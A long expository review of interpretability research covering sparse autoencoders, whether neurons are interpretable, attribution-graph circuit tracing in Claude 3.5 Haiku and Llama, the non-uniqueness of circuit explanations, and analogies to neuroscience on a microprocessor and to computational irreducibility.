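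Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 numbers, with about 20 features present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Yet the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The autoencoders had found the most common features and approximated the rest with learned features that did not match them. When all features were equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of them.

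On real language models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed an important component at random values or kept it close to them. The altered versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit what a model knows. One of the altered versions was only partly random, because it let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which is enough to align it considerably with something the model uses. Still, good scores alone don't show that a set of features is the model's own.

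### The return to neurons

Neurons don't have this problem, because they are part of the model's computation whether or not anyone can interpret them. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's activity as learned features do. They also used neurons to trace how a model reaches its outputs.

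Some learned features closely match individual neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 published transcoders for features whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, such features made up 6–37% of all features, depending on the model's size, but accounted for 58–83% of feature activations. They were also more likely than other features to reappear when training started from different random weights. Of 32,000 features, 9,800 reappeared, and 7,600 of these matched neurons. Of a million features, only 22,000 reappeared, so about 98% depended on the random starting weights. Slightly fewer than half of those 22,000 matched neurons.

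In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped find the best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. The researchers had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from them, but according to the essay, nothing in the network does so. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

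Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding during training to new inputs related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call these inputs unrelated.

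Neurons in models such as Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, can have negative as well as positive activations, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or "poles", separately. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, the essay estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though in an older model and with weaker tools. The 90% is the essay's best-known figure, but Cammarata describes it as a rough indication and the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

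### Three tests of single neurons

In a companion paper published in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that, like Kimi K3, uses only some of its MLPs for each token. They asked how many neurons matter at a time, how many functions each one has, and how well a description in words predicts a neuron's behaviour.

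For the first of these, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest activations in each layer and set the weakest 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. By the Chinchilla scaling law, a rise of that size in a model with a loss of 2.13 is like training with a little over a third of the computation. This is only a rough guide, since Qwen is a different kind of model. But the equivalent reduction in computation is much smaller than Bushnaq estimated for a single autoencoder, even though Tigges and colleagues removed activations in every layer.

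Researchers counted a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouping its activations accordingly. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a second, rarer function related to tornadoes.

They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test. Few random passages have anything to do with Colorado, so even a vague description would do well. Passages about Utah or Denver would be a harder test.

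In the more demanding simulation test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description, token by token. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A written description can therefore stand in for most of what a typical neuron contributes when it is most active, and the remaining 27% measures what the description leaves out.

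In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron's output makes the model more likely to write. Whatever activates a neuron, it can only add a multiple of one fixed set of numbers to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", though the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention the name.

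Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally have to do with the fact. The 1% is a narrower measure than Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron that always adds "John" counts as contributing one concept however mixed its inputs are. Predicting when it will be active still requires the list of inputs.

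### Thresholds, weak activations and a single model

Cammarata says in a footnote that the number of jobs a neuron has depends on where one stops counting. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether this makes one job or three depends on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it. It also depends on whether one counts related things, such as similar idioms in two languages, as one thing.

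Weak activations need checking because most of the good results concern strong ones. Tigges and colleagues report that most of a neuron's influence comes from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its range. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a language model could sort passages by the neuron or learned feature they activate. Neurons did about as well as learned features for the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the passages came from the whole range. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raises the average loss by only 2.9%, but that rise could still include some large errors on rare inputs.

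The figure of 92.2% also came from one model. A group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model needs on each token to stay within it. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, the share falls as the models grow. In Gemma 3 it drops from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs still rises steeply:

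| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even for the original model, the result depends on what one counts. Tigges and colleagues left one expert in each layer untouched because the model uses it for every token. Including that expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. If one ranks all the active neurons together, keeping 12% is enough. These shares are still small, so the basic finding holds. But for following a computation, the number of neurons matters more than the share, and that number grows as models improve. At one label per second, reading the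 labels of 286,000 neurons would take more than three days for a single token.

A related worry is that labels based on ordinary text may be least reliable in unusual situations. Models do unexpected things in those situations, which is largely why people want explanations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks how the neurons behave on gibberish, on patterns a model has to pick up from the prompt itself, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

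Cammarata, Tigges and their co-workers are at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and would benefit commercially if networks turned out to be readable. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026), OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Arora, Shabalin, Shone and their co-authors, who work elsewhere, found results that partly agree with Goodfire's. None of them tested the 90% figure directly, but inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study that will.

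### What remains of superposition

A model whose neurons are each easy to interpret can still have superposition. Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons all write to a residual stream that is only 4,096 numbers wide at each position. If each neuron had a single, distinct job, the stream would have to carry more than a hundred times as many features as it has numbers, so their directions would have to overlap. The residual stream has no neurons to label, and reading it directly still poses the problem that sparse autoencoders were meant to solve.

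The dispute is therefore about the MLP neurons, where the best evidence for superposition comes from two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a detector for each of 1,500 common phrases of this kind. The best learned feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best single neuron did so in almost none. Each phrase is still rare, and superposition would pack rare features together. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons rose to 20.1%.

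Elhage and colleagues would have expected that rise, because one of their working definitions of a feature was a property to which a large enough network reliably dedicates a neuron. Cleaner neurons in larger models therefore fit their view as well as Cammarata's. The two views differ on what a network does when it runs short of neurons. Under superposition, it packs features that rarely occur together into the same neurons, whether or not the features are related. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car. This is good evidence against arbitrary packing in that image model, but it does not explain why language models have learnable features for word pairs and hardly any neurons for them.

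### From labelled parts to a surveyable whole

A good label makes one neuron's behaviour surveyable, at least where the neuron is strongly active. The label is short, anyone with the model can check it, it predicts activity on new text, and simulation measures its error. A full set of labels would also serve as an index. To test whether a model is using information about Colorado, someone could look up the relevant neurons, watch them during a run and switch them off. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), have already used neurons to help find hidden behaviours in models.

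The index would be too long to take in. Llama-3.1-8B has more than 900,000 poles, and at 15 words each, their labels would fill about 140 books of 100,000 words. The bigger difficulty is that a reader who remembered every label would still not know how the neurons combine.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, describe six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". Switching off any one of them has almost no effect, because the others compensate. Switching off all six changes the probability of the model's most likely next word by an average of 0.42, from a starting value of 0.57. When the researchers kept these six neurons and four others that are active on many kinds of text, but removed the other MLP neurons in those layers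 (about 86,000), the same probability changed by only 0.08. The researchers learned this from experiments on the group, and correct labels for the six neurons would not have revealed it.

Shilov and colleagues, who also work mainly at Goodfire, used ten million pieces of text to search for such groups automatically, and found thousands. When they tested the groups on new text, a group of at most 128 neurons could account for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction for 10.3% of prompts. For 3.3% of prompts, this was true of twelve or more of the model's 32 layers. Better search methods may raise these figures, but some computations may involve too many neurons for any small group to account for them.

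Anthropic did much to establish the plan of taking networks apart completely. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted its focus over the past year from that plan to research that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as explaining particular instances of unwanted behaviour. To explain such an instance, researchers need to know which parts of the network were involved in that output and how they affected one another.

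## Tracing how a model reaches an answer

Researchers use the term "circuit" for the parts of a network that produced an answer and the connections between them. To test a proposed circuit, they change one of its parts and check whether the answer changes as they predicted.

The best-known work of this kind is a pair of papers from Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

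### From a prompt to a graph

The method starts with one prompt and one token of the model's response. The researchers replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the MLPs' outputs. Each transcoder feature takes input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated outputs at that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

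The replacement model imitates the original imperfectly, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms, called error nodes, that make up the difference. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on the others, and hold them fixed. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

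With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

contribution = activation of the source × weight from source to target

Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 3 to the Austin feature's input. If a feature for capitals contributes 2 and an error node contributes −0.5, the total input is 4.5. If the researchers reverse the Texas feature by setting it to −2, its contribution should become −3 and the total −1.5, which is too low for the Austin feature to be active.

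These contributions form an attribution graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. To prune it, the researchers turn contributions into shares and multiply these along each path to the answer. Ignoring signs, Texas supplies 3 of the 5.5 units that reach the Austin feature in the example, or 55%. If the Austin feature supplies 40% of the input to the final score, this path carries 22% of the influence. Pruning keeps the features with the most influence over all paths. It typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections.

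For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs of different sizes by a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for:

| Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then group the remaining features by hand, putting together, for instance, all those that respond to "Dallas". Finally, they suppress or strengthen a group in the original model and compare the effect with the graph.

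### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". It could be recalling a similar sentence it memorised, or it could be identifying the state first and then the state's capital. The graph contained both kinds of path. One ran from Dallas features to Texas features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Another ran from the Dallas features straight to "Austin".

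Lindsey and colleagues labelled the groups of features, then tested them. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model answered with something other than a capital.

They also ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin gives no reason to expect Sacramento. The experiment does not measure how much of the usual answer comes from the two-step path and how much from the memorised link.

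### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph showed two main calculations running in parallel. One was approximate, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feeding into a feature for sums near 92. The other used only the last digits, and its central feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promoted sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

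When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The answer's approximate size stayed the same, but its last digit changed to 8, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph had correctly predicted which calculation would fail and which would still work, but not the resulting digit.

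The researchers could also check their labels more strictly than usual on addition, because they could run all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and see when each feature was active. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on passages of text. For example, they had labelled the feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for topics like refusals, where nobody can list all the cases.

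### What the replacement leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7% in reproducing the MLPs' outputs. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a replacement without any corrections in an 18-layer research model. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude uninteresting ones.

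When a request for malware was written with scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Fixing the attention patterns causes a different gap. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because a feature marked B as correct, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, since that step depended on attention.

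The replacement model can also reach the right output in a different way from the original. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models and compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The tests of individual circuits are more lenient, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect.

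### Circuits made of neurons

Tracing circuits directly in a model's neurons avoids the reconstruction errors of a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons worked clearly worse than transcoders, but in a test that set all weak activations to zero. Arora and colleagues kept the weak activations and used a better method of estimating how much each neuron contributes.

Their main test was whether Llama-3.1-8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They measured the model's margin, the score of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. They then kept only the neurons in a proposed circuit and fixed all others at their average activations:

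faithfulness = (margin with the circuit only − margin with every neuron averaged) / (margin of the full model − margin with every neuron averaged)

If the margin is 5 for the full model, 1 with every neuron averaged, and 4.6 for the circuit alone, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. A second test averages only the circuit's neurons and keeps the rest. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the same ratio should be close to 0. Arora and colleagues came close to perfect results on both tests with about 200 neurons, or 0.04% of the total, using sentences they had not used to find the circuit.

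To find out how the neurons interact, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important ones and estimated the connections between them. A circuit needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, far more than anyone could read.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of the model. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups that match the ones from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and steering five of the six changed the model's top answer. The agreement between two different models is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which groups to look for when they chose the 23. In a less selective test, they adjusted the strength of a single neuron for naming a capital, which made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in a majority of 50 such questions.

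### What makes an explanation valid

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation:

- It is about the network itself, not the software around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- It traces an unbroken chain of causes from input to output.
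- Evidence could show it to be false.

They also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. A behaviourally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the model, and an explanatorily faithful one also matches the steps in between. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That method gives 95, but the graph shows different steps.

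Attribution graphs meet the third condition only in part, because error nodes and fixed attention patterns break the chain. The cross-layer design can also hide steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with ordinary transcoders had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents how the original model works if that model does reinforce the idea of Copenhagen step by step.

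Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's internal computations determine one ideal explanation of it, for researchers to approximate. Researchers can aim for that explanation only if their tests can distinguish it from other explanations.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

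Next they tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as OR or AND. Many neurons allowed more than one reading. Suppose a neuron's activation is half the sum of its two inputs. Which gate it computes depends on where one draws the line between 0 and 1:

| Inputs | Activation | Line at 0.25 | Line at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
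| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate | | OR | AND |

Méloux and colleagues found an average of 536 combinations of readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all, counting only those that were consistent throughout the circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the network. One can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". For a proposed algorithm, the researchers looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They then copied those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms by hand and found 159 ways of matching them to neurons that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

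As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because they count the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations. A network with backup parts will have several circuits that work. Language models have such parts too, like the six neurons for "an" that compensate for one another. But some of the explanations attribute different algorithms to the network, and the tests could not show which was right. This has also happened outside such artificial searches, as when two groups gave different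 explanations of networks that combine shuffles and both had experiments to support them.

### Explanations of random networks

More troublingly, a method may find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

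*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results for neural networks. In its simplest example, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) predicted this better than chance. The correlations were weak enough for a standard correction to remove them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss as chance, because a random network still carries information about the words it receives, even though this one had learned nothing about film reviews.

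Feature descriptions have the same problem, as Heap and colleagues showed with sparse autoencoders. Interventions do not fully solve it. The paper cites work by Sutter and colleagues in which an intervention-based method matched algorithms to random networks. If researchers can choose freely how to translate activations into the algorithm's variables, the match may come from the translation rather than from the network.

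### Controls, stronger tests and several levels

One remedy is to run the same analysis on networks that lack the supposed mechanism. An explanation should count only if it does clearly better on the trained network than on these controls. A small number of controls can be enough. If the trained network beats all of 20 randomised versions, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1 in 21.

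A fully random network would be too easy a control for the Dallas question, since it would not answer "Austin". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising a single block of the network, or using a partly trained version. One could also keep the trained model and replace the Texas features with unrelated ones of the same strength. If that often produced state capitals too, the answer "Sacramento" would be much weaker evidence.

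Researchers can also use more demanding interventions. Switching the Texas features off could change the answer merely by damaging the model, so swapping in another state's features tests a more specific prediction. Each additional test can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. But the XOR algorithms had already passed swapping tests, so passing them doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one that fits.

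Preferring the simplest explanation is of limited help, because many circuits can be equally small. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for further criteria in the philosophy of science. They find that current methods often don't consider whether an explanation is simple, unifies different observations, or appeals to general principles.

Another reply is that a network can have several correct explanations at different levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that any explanation is relative to a chosen level of precision, and that this choice depends on what the explanation is for. For example, Ameisen and colleagues describe addition in terms of rough sizes and last digits, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, as in the Clock algorithm. The two descriptions are largely compatible,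 although some features, such as one for sums beginning with 9, do not fit the circles.

This reply does not apply to the XOR networks, because Méloux and colleagues had fixed both the question and the level of description. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation helps people predict and control a model. That is a reasonable standard for making behaviour surveyable, but only where the rival explanations make the same predictions. XOR has only four possible input combinations, and every perfect circuit is right on all of them. But two explanations of a language model can agree on every prompt tried so far and disagree on the next one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, or at least say which alternatives they have not ruled out.

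### From one prompt to others

The diagram of the Dallas circuit is small enough to take in at a glance, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the interventions. Outsiders can do this with Llama but not with Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public. The size of the diagram's error is harder to establish. Ameisen and colleagues measured how complete their pruned graphs were, but deliberately did not measure this for the simplified diagrams, which leave out necessary but uninteresting parts. A trained researcher needs one to two hours to get a clear picture of one graph, so a 300-token answer, at one graph per token, would take at least 300 hours.

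Strictly, each graph applies only to its own prompt, since the error nodes and attention patterns come from that prompt. The model may or may not use the same circuit on other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups that the three languages seemed to share, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

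Lindsey and colleagues found that the addition circuit's feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in astronomical tables and journal citations. In one citation, the model had to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected from the account of 36 + 59. They do not know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

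To describe a circuit for all prompts, researchers would need connections that do not depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues can calculate these, but many have no effect because they link features that are never active together. Restricting the analysis to two-digit addition made most of the connections understandable, but 2,931 features were prominent on these problems in the 18-layer model.

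Arora and colleagues' circuits for verb agreement apply to new sentences, but those sentences follow the same few templates as the ones used to find the circuits. The circuit for the Dallas question lets a user predict what happens if someone swaps Texas for California, but not which other cities the model will place in the wrong state.

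## Simulating a network without explaining it

Someone who wants to know which other cities Claude 3.5 Haiku places in the wrong state can ask it about all of them. No account of its behaviour is more accurate, because a copy of a network returns exactly what the original returns, given the same input and the same random choices. Anyone with a copy can also answer what-if questions by changing a word of the prompt, or a weight, and running it again. But a copy is as large as the network itself, so its owner can predict everything the network does without being able to explain any of it.

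With unlimited runs and measurements, an explanation might eventually emerge from the data. Two neuroscientists tried this on a machine that engineers already understood.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, and all their connections. The resulting simulation could run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each.

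Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two stored numbers. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the usual methods of neuroscience would lead to this description.

They began with lesions, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Lesions to 1,565 transistors made no difference, and lesions to 1,560 stopped all the games from starting. Lesions to about 200 stopped two games, and lesions to 186 stopped only one. Each transistor helps to carry out some simple function, such as addition, so it would be misleading for a neuroscientist to call one of these 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor". The finding would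 probably not carry over to a fourth game.

Jonas and Kording also plotted tuning curves, which relate a part's activity to some property of the outside world. A few transistors switched on much more often at certain brightnesses of the last pixel drawn. They knew the five transistors they picked out were not directly related to brightness, and suspected the curves reflected different stages of the game.

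Correlations were no more helpful. Most pairs among 64 transistors were almost uncorrelated, but assuming that the transistors worked independently gave very poor predictions of how many would be active together. Brain recordings show the same combination, which neuroscientists often take as a clue to how neurons interact. Jonas and Kording also tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped to predict activity in another. The test correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal, which are real signals but don't explain how the chip processes information.

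The methods failed largely because a whole game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from lesions if they had controlled which instruction the chip was executing. A better theory would also have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes showing that a part matters from showing what it does. Temporarily silencing one area of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but a bird that loses the area permanently soon recovers its song. Silencing the area suddenly also disturbs other circuits, so that experiment alone would exaggerate the area's role.

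### Is a network like a chip?

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison with brains "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains vary their responses to the same situation, and they have spare circuits that take over when others fail. A chip can run any number of programs, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". Benster also objects, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy like the chip's.

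A trained network is somewhere in between. It computes the same scores for the same input every time, as a chip would. But it has backup parts, such as the six neurons for "an", and no program apart from its weights. Nobody designed its parts to form a hierarchy, so there may be no textbook diagram to discover.

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, object to the chip experiment itself because nobody was playing the games and none of the analyses tested a hypothesis about what the chip had to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and only then ask how the chip makes this happen. The criticism is fair, and it explains why some work on language models has done better. In the Dallas experiment, for example, Lindsey and colleagues tested a hypothesis about the model's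 steps. If they had instead switched off neurons one by one and recorded which tasks failed, their work would have been much closer to the study of the chip.

The neuroscientist Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, recommends trying out neuroscience's methods on trained networks instead of chips. Artificial neurons resemble real ones more than transistors do. Researchers are also less likely to find what they already know to be there, because nobody knows in advance how the network works. They would have to test their explanation by predicting the results of new experiments. However, when a method finds nothing in a network, there may have been nothing simple to find, whereas Jonas and Kording could be sure that the methods were at fault when they failed on the chip.

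### Systems without a shortcut

For some systems, simulation may be the best anyone can do. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called such systems computationally irreducible. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) describes the idea informally as "there is no formula that directly gives step n", so one has to work through all the earlier steps. A strict definition also has to exclude methods that follow almost the same steps in a different form. Zwirn and Delahaye proposed such a definition in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) and proved that no method can compute the nth state of a system that meets it faster than simulating the system.

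Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, argues that trained networks succeed because of irreducibility. In one experiment, he looked for a grid that would produce a pattern lasting exactly 50 steps. Each cell followed one of two simple rules. He repeatedly switched the rule in a randomly chosen cell, keeping the change unless it made the result worse, until the grid met the goal. Most of the resulting grids had no recognisable mechanism. A simple solution existed, with the second rule in a single well-chosen place, but the procedure usually missed it. Wolfram concludes that training finds complicated computations that happen to give the right results, and that we should therefore expect "limited pockets of computational reducibility" but no "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does.

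Irreducibility doesn't justify so strong a conclusion, because a system's broad behaviour can be predictable even when its details are not. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed this in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, using rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 146, one of the two rules in Wolfram's grid, the new value is 1 if the three cells are 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. The patterns look random, and the rule may well be irreducible, though nobody has proved it.

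Yet three adjacent 1s can arise only from five adjacent 1s, so an unbroken block of 1s loses one cell at each end at every step. We can therefore tell without running the system that a block of 101 will have 61 left after 20 steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and counted a group as 1 only if all its cells were 1. These groups follow rule 128, under which a group stays 1 only if both its neighbours are 1.

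They found a coarser description for 240 of the 256 rules of this kind. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because only one of the rules, rule 110, was known to be irreducible. The only predictable description they found for rule 110 was trivial, with every cell turning to 0 after one step. But one can build an irreducible system with a more interesting predictable part by giving each cell two values, one that follows rule 110 and one that follows rule 128.

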